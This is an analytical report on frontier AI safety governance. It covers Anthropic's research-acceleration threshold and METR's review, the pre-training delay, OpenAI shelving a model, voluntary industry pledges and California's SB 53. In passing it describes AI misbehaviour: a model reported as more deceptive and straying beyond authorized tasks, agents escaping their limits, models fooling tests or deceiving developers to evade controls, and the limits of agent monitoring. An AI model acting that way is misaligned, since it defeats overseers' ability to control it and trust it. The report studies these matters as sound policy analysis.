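Anthropic had been less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the version of the report that METR was allowed to read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

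Anthropic's public report gave the one figure that decided whether its models had crossed the threshold as "less than two", when it was 1.97. A company may round the numbers it publishes, but readers would not have guessed from this wording that the figure was so close to two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

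The report was also slightly out of date when it appeared. Another July amendment let Anthropic assess its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the company chose the earliest date allowed, July 15. It wanted to avoid last-minute changes to a document that should stay useful for months. That is sensible for a long report, but METR learned that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

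The July rewording of the threshold probably did not change the result, because Anthropic's progress was speeding up and the exception for level progress did not apply.

### What METR found

METR's wider assessment took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR plotted the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including the three unreleased ones, over time. It estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR put the overall speed-up at about 2 times, but thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

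METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of it. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.) A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

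Anthropic's figures suggest that people still direct most of the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight, in 26% of the research and development that Anthropic measured, up from under 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area. It therefore still looked some way from replacing researchers, though it was very close to the threshold for accelerating research.

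METR concluded about the August report that the risk was low but that the models might have crossed the threshold by July 15. These conclusions are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which should come before the danger is severe. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July. By November some people were more definite. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a comment by METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that, from reading her colleagues' report and the policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already.

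The plausible range of 1.3 to 3 included the threshold of 2, so the measurement could not show clearly whether the threshold had been reached. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to make that judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions. On November 5, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood relative to the policy.

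### The determination in the prospectus

The answer came five days later, in the prospectus Anthropic was preparing for its share sale. A company can be held liable if its prospectus misleads investors. Zinner (2026) compares three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
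| November 2 | It had in fact failed to notice one in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

In the last version, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Yet Anthropic had written on November 9, in the technical report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model, that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true, because one is about a particular model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Two days after the final filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

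The policy let Anthropic act on forecasts as well as observations. There is a good case for this, because benchmark scores reflect research that staff did months earlier, and a company that waits for them will always be late. Anthropic also deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met when it could have said that its current models did not meet it. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss because of the redactions. The public therefore cannot see the evidence for the most important finding that Anthropic has made under its policy.

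### What the policy then required

Anthropic's plan for models past this threshold consists of safety projects and reports, most of which it had begun before November.

| What version 3.4 calls for | What Anthropic had done |
|---|---|
| Ambitious research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers | Started two |
| Central logs of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for threats from people or models | Begun to monitor agents at scale |
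| Systematic tests of how Claude tends to behave, including attempts to fool the testing methods | Done part of the work, then retired the related Roadmap goal |
| An internal team better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its reward programmes | Achieved early |
| Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one independent reviewer | Published the August report, whose section on automated research METR reviewed |

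The second item is probably the hardest. Business Today reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system picked out one or two transcripts per thousand, and human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week. The monitoring is extensive, but these figures don't measure how much misconduct it misses. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose sight of some processes, making them hard for any group of people to understand and control.

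Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to stop when a model reaches the threshold. It includes much stricter standards for that point, such as security that can keep out most state attackers, but only as recommendations to the industry.

Even the firmer duties may not have taken effect. The compulsory outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and the promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. On November 10 Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold as a company, but it did not name a model that had. It could therefore argue that it had no highly capable model yet and that the review requirement did not apply. One promise to delay does cover models that the company "will imminently develop", but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Because the policy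 allows a company to cross a threshold by forecast, it should specify which duties apply when that happens.

### The six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company wanted time to better protect its weights and strengthen the model's alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the decision.

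The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those fixes are evidence of serious effort, but also of how many security problems the systems had before.

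Version 3.4 of the policy did not require the delay, and Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. The policy sets no general standard that Anthropic must meet before pre-training, and neither of its promises to delay seems to have applied. One depends on no competitor being likely to catch up soon, which Anthropic could hardly claim, since Amodei said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The other depends on strong evidence that every close competitor has its risks under control.

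The threshold may still have influenced the decision. Amodei had called for slower progress on September 12, and ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that the company explained this apparent contradiction by saying the call concerned models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic expected to be able to train such models soon and said existing safeguards would not be enough for them. By that reasoning, the time to slow down was when the company was found to have met the threshold because of its future models. The delay followed 20 days later. Amodei gave improved safety, not the policy, as the reason, so the link is plausible but unproven.

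The delay went further than some readers of Anthropic's prospectus had expected. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi had concluded that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. thezvi also read its business plan as depending on AI that improves AI, so postponing the next model had a commercial cost. Amodei still thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

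It is unclear how much a six-week delay can improve safety. If METR is right about the pace, six weeks now bring as much progress as twelve did before October 2025. Anthropic therefore gives up more progress by waiting than the length of the delay suggests, but its safety staff also have less time for each step forward. The company has tied the delay to higher standards of safety and security, but its policy does not contain them. Outsiders can check in January whether pre-training has begun, but it will be much harder for them to check whether the company was ready.

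### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it shelved the model for safety reasons, Dagens PS reports, citing the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the same day as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

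OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. These thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas the reported problems, deception and straying from a task, concern how it tends to behave. Even a fairly weak model can be deceptive. Jain also referred to company standards rather than a threshold. This evidence suggests that OpenAI's managers chose to hold the model back without the framework requiring it.

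The framework could have mattered in one way. It requires OpenAI to put adequate safeguards around a model with dangerous abilities before releasing it, and some safeguards depend on the model's cooperation. If GPT-6.1 Astra had such abilities and kept ignoring its limits, the alignment tests would have been evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and the framework would then have ruled out a release. This is possible, since OpenAI had said in August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. But the public explanation did not depend on the framework.

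Shelving the model was also easier than it might have been, because GPT-6 Astra was already selling well enough that Reuters, as cited by Dagens PS, described Claude Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's answer to it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's managers gave up a product launch for several weeks, though no written rule clearly required it. That speaks well of them, but another management team could release a similar model without breaking any publicly known rule.

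### Thresholds as triggers

At the biological weapons threshold, Anthropic could build the safeguards in time, and doubt about the model was a reason to use them. For automated research, the company could not achieve the strongest safeguards, and it had already changed its policy so that it would not have to stop without them. Neither threshold forced a company to make a large sacrifice against its managers' wishes, so these cases do not show whether a threshold would do so.

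Two companies are also a small and unusual sample. METR counts ten others with safety frameworks, and these two were leading the field and had money to spare. The public hears about a threshold mainly when a company announces that a model has reached it. If a developer wrongly judged a model to be just under a threshold, that model would not appear in this record, and the gap between 1.97 and "less than two" shows how easily that could happen.

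thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* predicts that companies will modify a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. Anthropic's record partly supports this. The company removed the lower research threshold less than three weeks after admitting that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached it, and it reworded the higher one twice in 2026. But in November it declared the higher threshold met, when it could have reworded it again.

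A threshold is a poor trigger if experts with full access to the data cannot agree whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. One of Amodei's November measures comes close to this. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable, though the model can work on safety and security once the company has cleared it for internal use. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants a law to require, but nobody has to estimate the speed of AI research to know when it starts.

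## What have companies promised to governments, and have they kept those promises?

A company can't reword a pledge that its competitors have also signed the way it can reword its own capability threshold with its board's agreement. Leading AI developers have joined five such pledges since July 2023. Four directly involved governments, and the fifth, the Dumfries House Principles, came out of talks that King Charles III convened. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five. None carries a known penalty, so the pledges differ mainly in how specific they are and whether they set a deadline.

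| Pledge | Companies that signed | Most specific promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | A public report on each significant new model | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | A published safety framework | February 2025 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | An outside auditor and a board committee | None at first, then dates from December 31, 2026 |
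| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | Shared alerts about serious incidents | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Ten general principles | None known |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

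The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises by AI companies. They would test their models for dangers, such as helping with biological weapons or copying themselves, and have outside experts do some of the testing. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard their model weights against thieves and disloyal staff, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what significant new models could and could not do, study AI's risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

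The promises about particular models at first covered only models more powerful overall than anything the industry had already released. A company could therefore launch its best model yet without owing the public a report on it, as long as a competitor had already released a stronger one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that in September the government changed the point of comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

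The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The text does not specify whether a state law would count. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo the companies' promises.

### How well the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked all 16 signatories against them, using what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. For example, a company earned a point for empowering its trust and safety team if it publicly identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned that point. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

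The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect the gap arose because the promises suited the first group's business better. Some of the later signatories hardly develop their own models, so a promise to guard model weights has little relevance to them.

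| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing for dangers | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is partly a result of the scoring method, which gave full marks to companies that make no sound or image models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still better than the score for any other promise. The bottom score has two values because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and 100% in another. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

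A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. Of the eight promises, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a zero often means only that the researchers found no public evidence. This limitation matters most for model weights, because publishing detailed defences would help a thief steal them. Still, each indicator on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

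The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though message encryption on its platforms hides child sexual abuse from anyone trying to detect it. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the promise was too vague to support a stricter test, and they doubt that promises this vague mean much.

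The study also cannot show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior. Every company reported what its models could do, and most would surely have done so without it. In 2024, MIT Technology Review had asked the original seven companies about their progress, and six replied. Its findings were broadly similar to the study's, with good evidence of testing and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing.

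Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report about six months after making a pledge, listing what they have done to keep each promise. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its pledges to its actions. Such a page contains only the company's own account, but it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

### The Seoul commitments

The pledge closest to a scaling commitment dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed it, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

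The signatories also agreed that each company's framework should set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. A company would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. The companies could withhold sensitive details from the public, but they were supposed to share more with trusted outsiders, including their own governments.

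Comparing the original signatories with the list of published frameworks that METR compiled in December 2025 gives a simple record.

| Record | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published by the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published a draft by the deadline | xAI |
| Not on METR's list ten months after the deadline | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

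Ten of the sixteen companies produced at least a draft on time. Most of those without an existing policy waited until the first days of February 2025 to publish. xAI promised to revise its draft within three months but missed that deadline and published the revision in August.

Nobody has penalised any of the six missing companies, though they are not equally at fault. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed and was no longer competing to build the most advanced models. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, have no such excuse, and neither had published a full framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026.

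Several frameworks on METR's list lack capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, although the signatories had agreed to include both.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, because the company no longer names a level of risk it would consider too high regardless of what its competitors do. A company can therefore remain on the list of those that published a policy while withdrawing the most demanding commitment it made in Seoul.

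### Late and missing safety reports

Signatories of both pledges have also argued with critics over when a company must publish a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, describing the release as experimental, and published a report about three weeks later. TIME reported in August that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

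OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate report, and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model, the term for the most advanced models. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised this, and xAI published a report in August.

Google and OpenAI both had an answer because the pledges let them interpret the terms themselves. The 2023 text commits companies to a report on each "significant" public release, but it doesn't define "significant" or set a deadline. If a company decides which models count as significant, experimental or frontier, it also decides when it has to report. A three-week delay is short for corporate reporting, but millions of people can use a model in that time.

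### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document at the White House. News reports call it either the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" or the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives the two names as a single title. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, so the Accord is not limited to systems that surpass people.

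The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which later documents list instead. Semafor and Politico reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea after talking with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the meeting, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win support for it. The heads of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges.

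#### Four layers of control

The Accord describes four layers, each of which is supposed to catch failures in the others.

| Layer | Its job |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and stop them from hacking into systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
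| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes what they find |

Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for eleven months on its contractors' platforms. An internal team whose only job was to check internal controls like these might have noticed within days. If the team missed it, an outside auditor could have asked for a list of every place where the models ran and tested the filters in each one. The board committee would then have heard about the problem from the auditor as well as from management.

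The layers resemble ordinary banking practice and the internal audit function that Jonas Schuett recommends for AI companies. National Law Review calls the outside auditor the most interesting part, because management should not be the only judge of its own controls. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions unanswered.

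The main weakness is that an auditor can confirm only that a company's controls work "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If one developer intends its filter to stop 99% of requests for help with a weapon and another intends to stop 70%, both companies pass as long as each filter performs as designed. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord also does not set capability thresholds or require anyone to delay a model, so it is not a scaling commitment in the strict sense.

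#### "Morally binding"

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no legal force of its own. No agency supervises compliance, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump praised the companies for "self-policing", and the Accord gives officials no part in the audits. This differs somewhat from the government's approach in June, when the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

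Critics have also attacked the wording of the Accord, in which the companies "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove a breach. It was written by someone who used to work on agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The article finds a firm "will" only in the promise to meet regularly and set standards.

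That reading is slightly too harsh, because the companies did commit themselves to the four layers. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes a later passage in which the signatories say their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. But they were vague about how good each layer had to be and when it had to exist.

#### The dates agreed in December

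The companies settled part of the timing question on December 3, 2026, at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had set up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
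| December 31, 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timetable for its technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

LaCasse describes these deadlines as binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary. The wording on the board committee is especially weak. In the statement CNA quotes, the companies say only that they "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept its promise.

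Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. An experienced auditor might help the company write better standards, but it would then be less independent when judging whether those standards were good enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the auditor deadline without hiring anyone new, because the Accord allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, and both companies announced arrangements with outside evaluators in October and November. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that companies were already taking or had promised some of these steps. The Accord could have more effect on signatories that have not announced comparable arrangements.

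#### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord contains no technical standards for the audits. The standards due in January are internal to each company, so there could be six different sets. The signatories have promised to develop standards together, but Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

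Each company also chooses its own auditor, and the Accord sets no qualifications for the job. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a giant loophole. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business if companies had to use accredited auditors, but the question is fair. Financial auditors need a licence, and California has just passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors. The Accord has no similar process.

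The companies also do not promise to publish what the auditors find. The four layers are supposed to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the auditors' reports go to the board committee. A company could keep a bad report private and still truthfully announce that it had hired an auditor and convened its committee. METR's contract with Anthropic is much better for the public in this respect because it allows METR to publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval.

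Finally, companies face no penalties for missing the dates, though the government could still embarrass one that fell behind. The task force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, around the start of February and just after the last of the dates. Officials would by then have some idea of which companies kept to the timetable, though nothing obliges them to make it public.

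### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They did not agree on deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

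The incident alerts may be the most useful part because a company that learns how another's agents escaped their limits can check its own systems for the same weakness. But it will learn less if Google and Meta do not take part, and participating companies can still disagree about which incidents are serious.

The Dumfries House Principles are broader and vaguer. They followed about two months of negotiation that began at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse reports that the signatories agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep people in control of them. Other principles concern the environment, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear whether any of the principles are binding. For most of them, an outsider would struggle to name an action that would clearly be a violation, so they are more useful as a statement of shared values than as a commitment.

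### Which promises do companies keep?

The 2023 and Seoul pledges are old enough to compare. The two groups of 16 companies below overlap but are not the same.

| Promise | Could outsiders see the result? | Was there a deadline? | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | Yes | No | 16 of 16 |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes | Yes | 10 of 16 |
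| Report safety evaluations (2023) | Yes | No | 5 of 16 |
| Share non-public information about risks with the government (2023) | Rarely | No | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI (2023) | Yes | No | 0 of 16 |

Commercial interest explains the highest scores in the table well, because a report on a model's capabilities also advertises the model, while a report on its dangers does not. But the scores reflect a company's interest in disclosing its practices, which can differ from its interest in carrying them out. For example, every developer wants to protect its model weights from theft because they are among its most valuable property, but it gains little by describing its security measures.

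Rewards for reporting flaws do not fit this explanation. They cost little, improve the product and work only if outsiders know about them, so companies had good reason to offer and publicise them. Yet eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on this measure. Some may not have wanted strangers probing their models. Others may have put the task off because it had no deadline and no particular person was waiting for the result.

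Deadlines seem to help companies keep their promises. The best evidence is that many companies published frameworks just before the Paris summit, and it is hard to think of another reason so many would finish in the same few days. The effect looks smaller among the nine companies that had signed both pledges by the start of the Seoul summit. Seven of them published a framework by the Seoul deadline, and five had reported safety evaluations, which had no deadline, by the end of 2024. Cohere and Microsoft account for the whole difference. Two companies are too few to establish that deadlines help, and a general framework is also easier to write than an evaluation of a particular model.

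The type of company may matter more than the wording of its promise. Six of the Seoul signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six published a framework, compared with four of the other ten. The six also scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study. They are rich and have policy staff, and journalists notice when they miss a deadline. Mistral and Zhipu had the same deadline, also without penalties, but were apparently under less pressure to meet it.

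A clearly named document was probably important too, but the Seoul pledge combined it with a deadline, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Naming a document does not ensure its quality. xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft, and the median score in SaferAI's later study of frameworks was 18%.

Based on companies' record so far, all six signatories of the Accord will probably announce an internal team and an outside auditor by December 31 or soon after. Both steps are easy to do, publicly visible and tied to a deadline, and the White House is watching. The minimum standards due in January are harder to predict, because a company can adopt weak ones without outsiders noticing. The audits have no completion date, and the companies haven't promised a public report on them. Companies have most often failed to keep promises of this kind.

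## How do AI laws turn company frameworks into legal duties?

A large AI developer that ignores its own safety framework can now be taken to court in California, whereas a company that skips the audit it promised under the White House Accord faces no known penalty. California's legislature made companies legally responsible for following the frameworks they had begun to write voluntarily. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union reached a comparable arrangement in a different way, and its regulator has more power to demand safeguards beyond those a company has offered.

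### The mechanism, step by step

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, the year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text.

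A company's duties depend on the computing power it uses in training and on its revenue. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained such a model would have to publish basic facts about each release and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or face the law's fines.

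A large developer must write a framework and publish it on its website, describing its approach to ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models that only its staff use. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control. The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is much lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

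The company must then "comply with" its framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The law also forbids the company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Unlike the 2023 White House pledge, the law sets a deadline and covers any new or substantially modified frontier model, so it is much harder for a company to publish late and call the release experimental. The company must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. It must send the office a confidential summary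 of its assessments of the risk from internal use of its models every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

A large developer that breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

If a framework promises that outside specialists will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release, and the company releases one without the test, the Attorney General can sue the company for not following its framework. Falsely announcing that the test had taken place would be another violation. But if the framework had promised outside testing only "where appropriate", the Attorney General would have very little basis for suing over the missing test.

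### What the company still decides

SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each subject but sets no standard for how good the approach must be. The company chooses its thresholds and which safeguards apply at each one, and it can change both. If a change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. This is better than letting a company rewrite its framework silently, but no official has to accept the justification, and the company can work under its new rules for up to 30 days before outsiders see them.

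The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a dangerous model, the company would not have to file an incident report with the state until someone was hurt. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months that its bioweapons filters were off, and this would not seem to qualify either, since nobody has reported any harm from it. The only category that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

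### "Trust but verify"

The phrase people use for California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor's working group wrote before the legislature passed SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explained the idea at length for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in November 2026. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in bad policy because AI changes so fast, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. In their view, SB 53 eases the dilemma by generating evidence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

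So far, California has relied more on trusting companies than on checking their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough."

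Earlier drafts of the bill would have required more of companies. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that one draft required yearly independent audits from 2030, and that companies originally had to describe their protocols "in specific detail". Legislators dropped both requirements. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

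Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. "Trust but verify" favours more detail, because an official can check whether a company ran a test it had described, but not whether it acted "as appropriate". But detailed frameworks can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's models saturated its best tests of research ability within months, and a company that had listed every test in a legal document would have to keep running useless ones or amend the document constantly. A sensible compromise would be for the framework to specify what is unlikely to go out of date quickly, such as who decides, when testing must happen and what the public will learn, and let the company update the tests.

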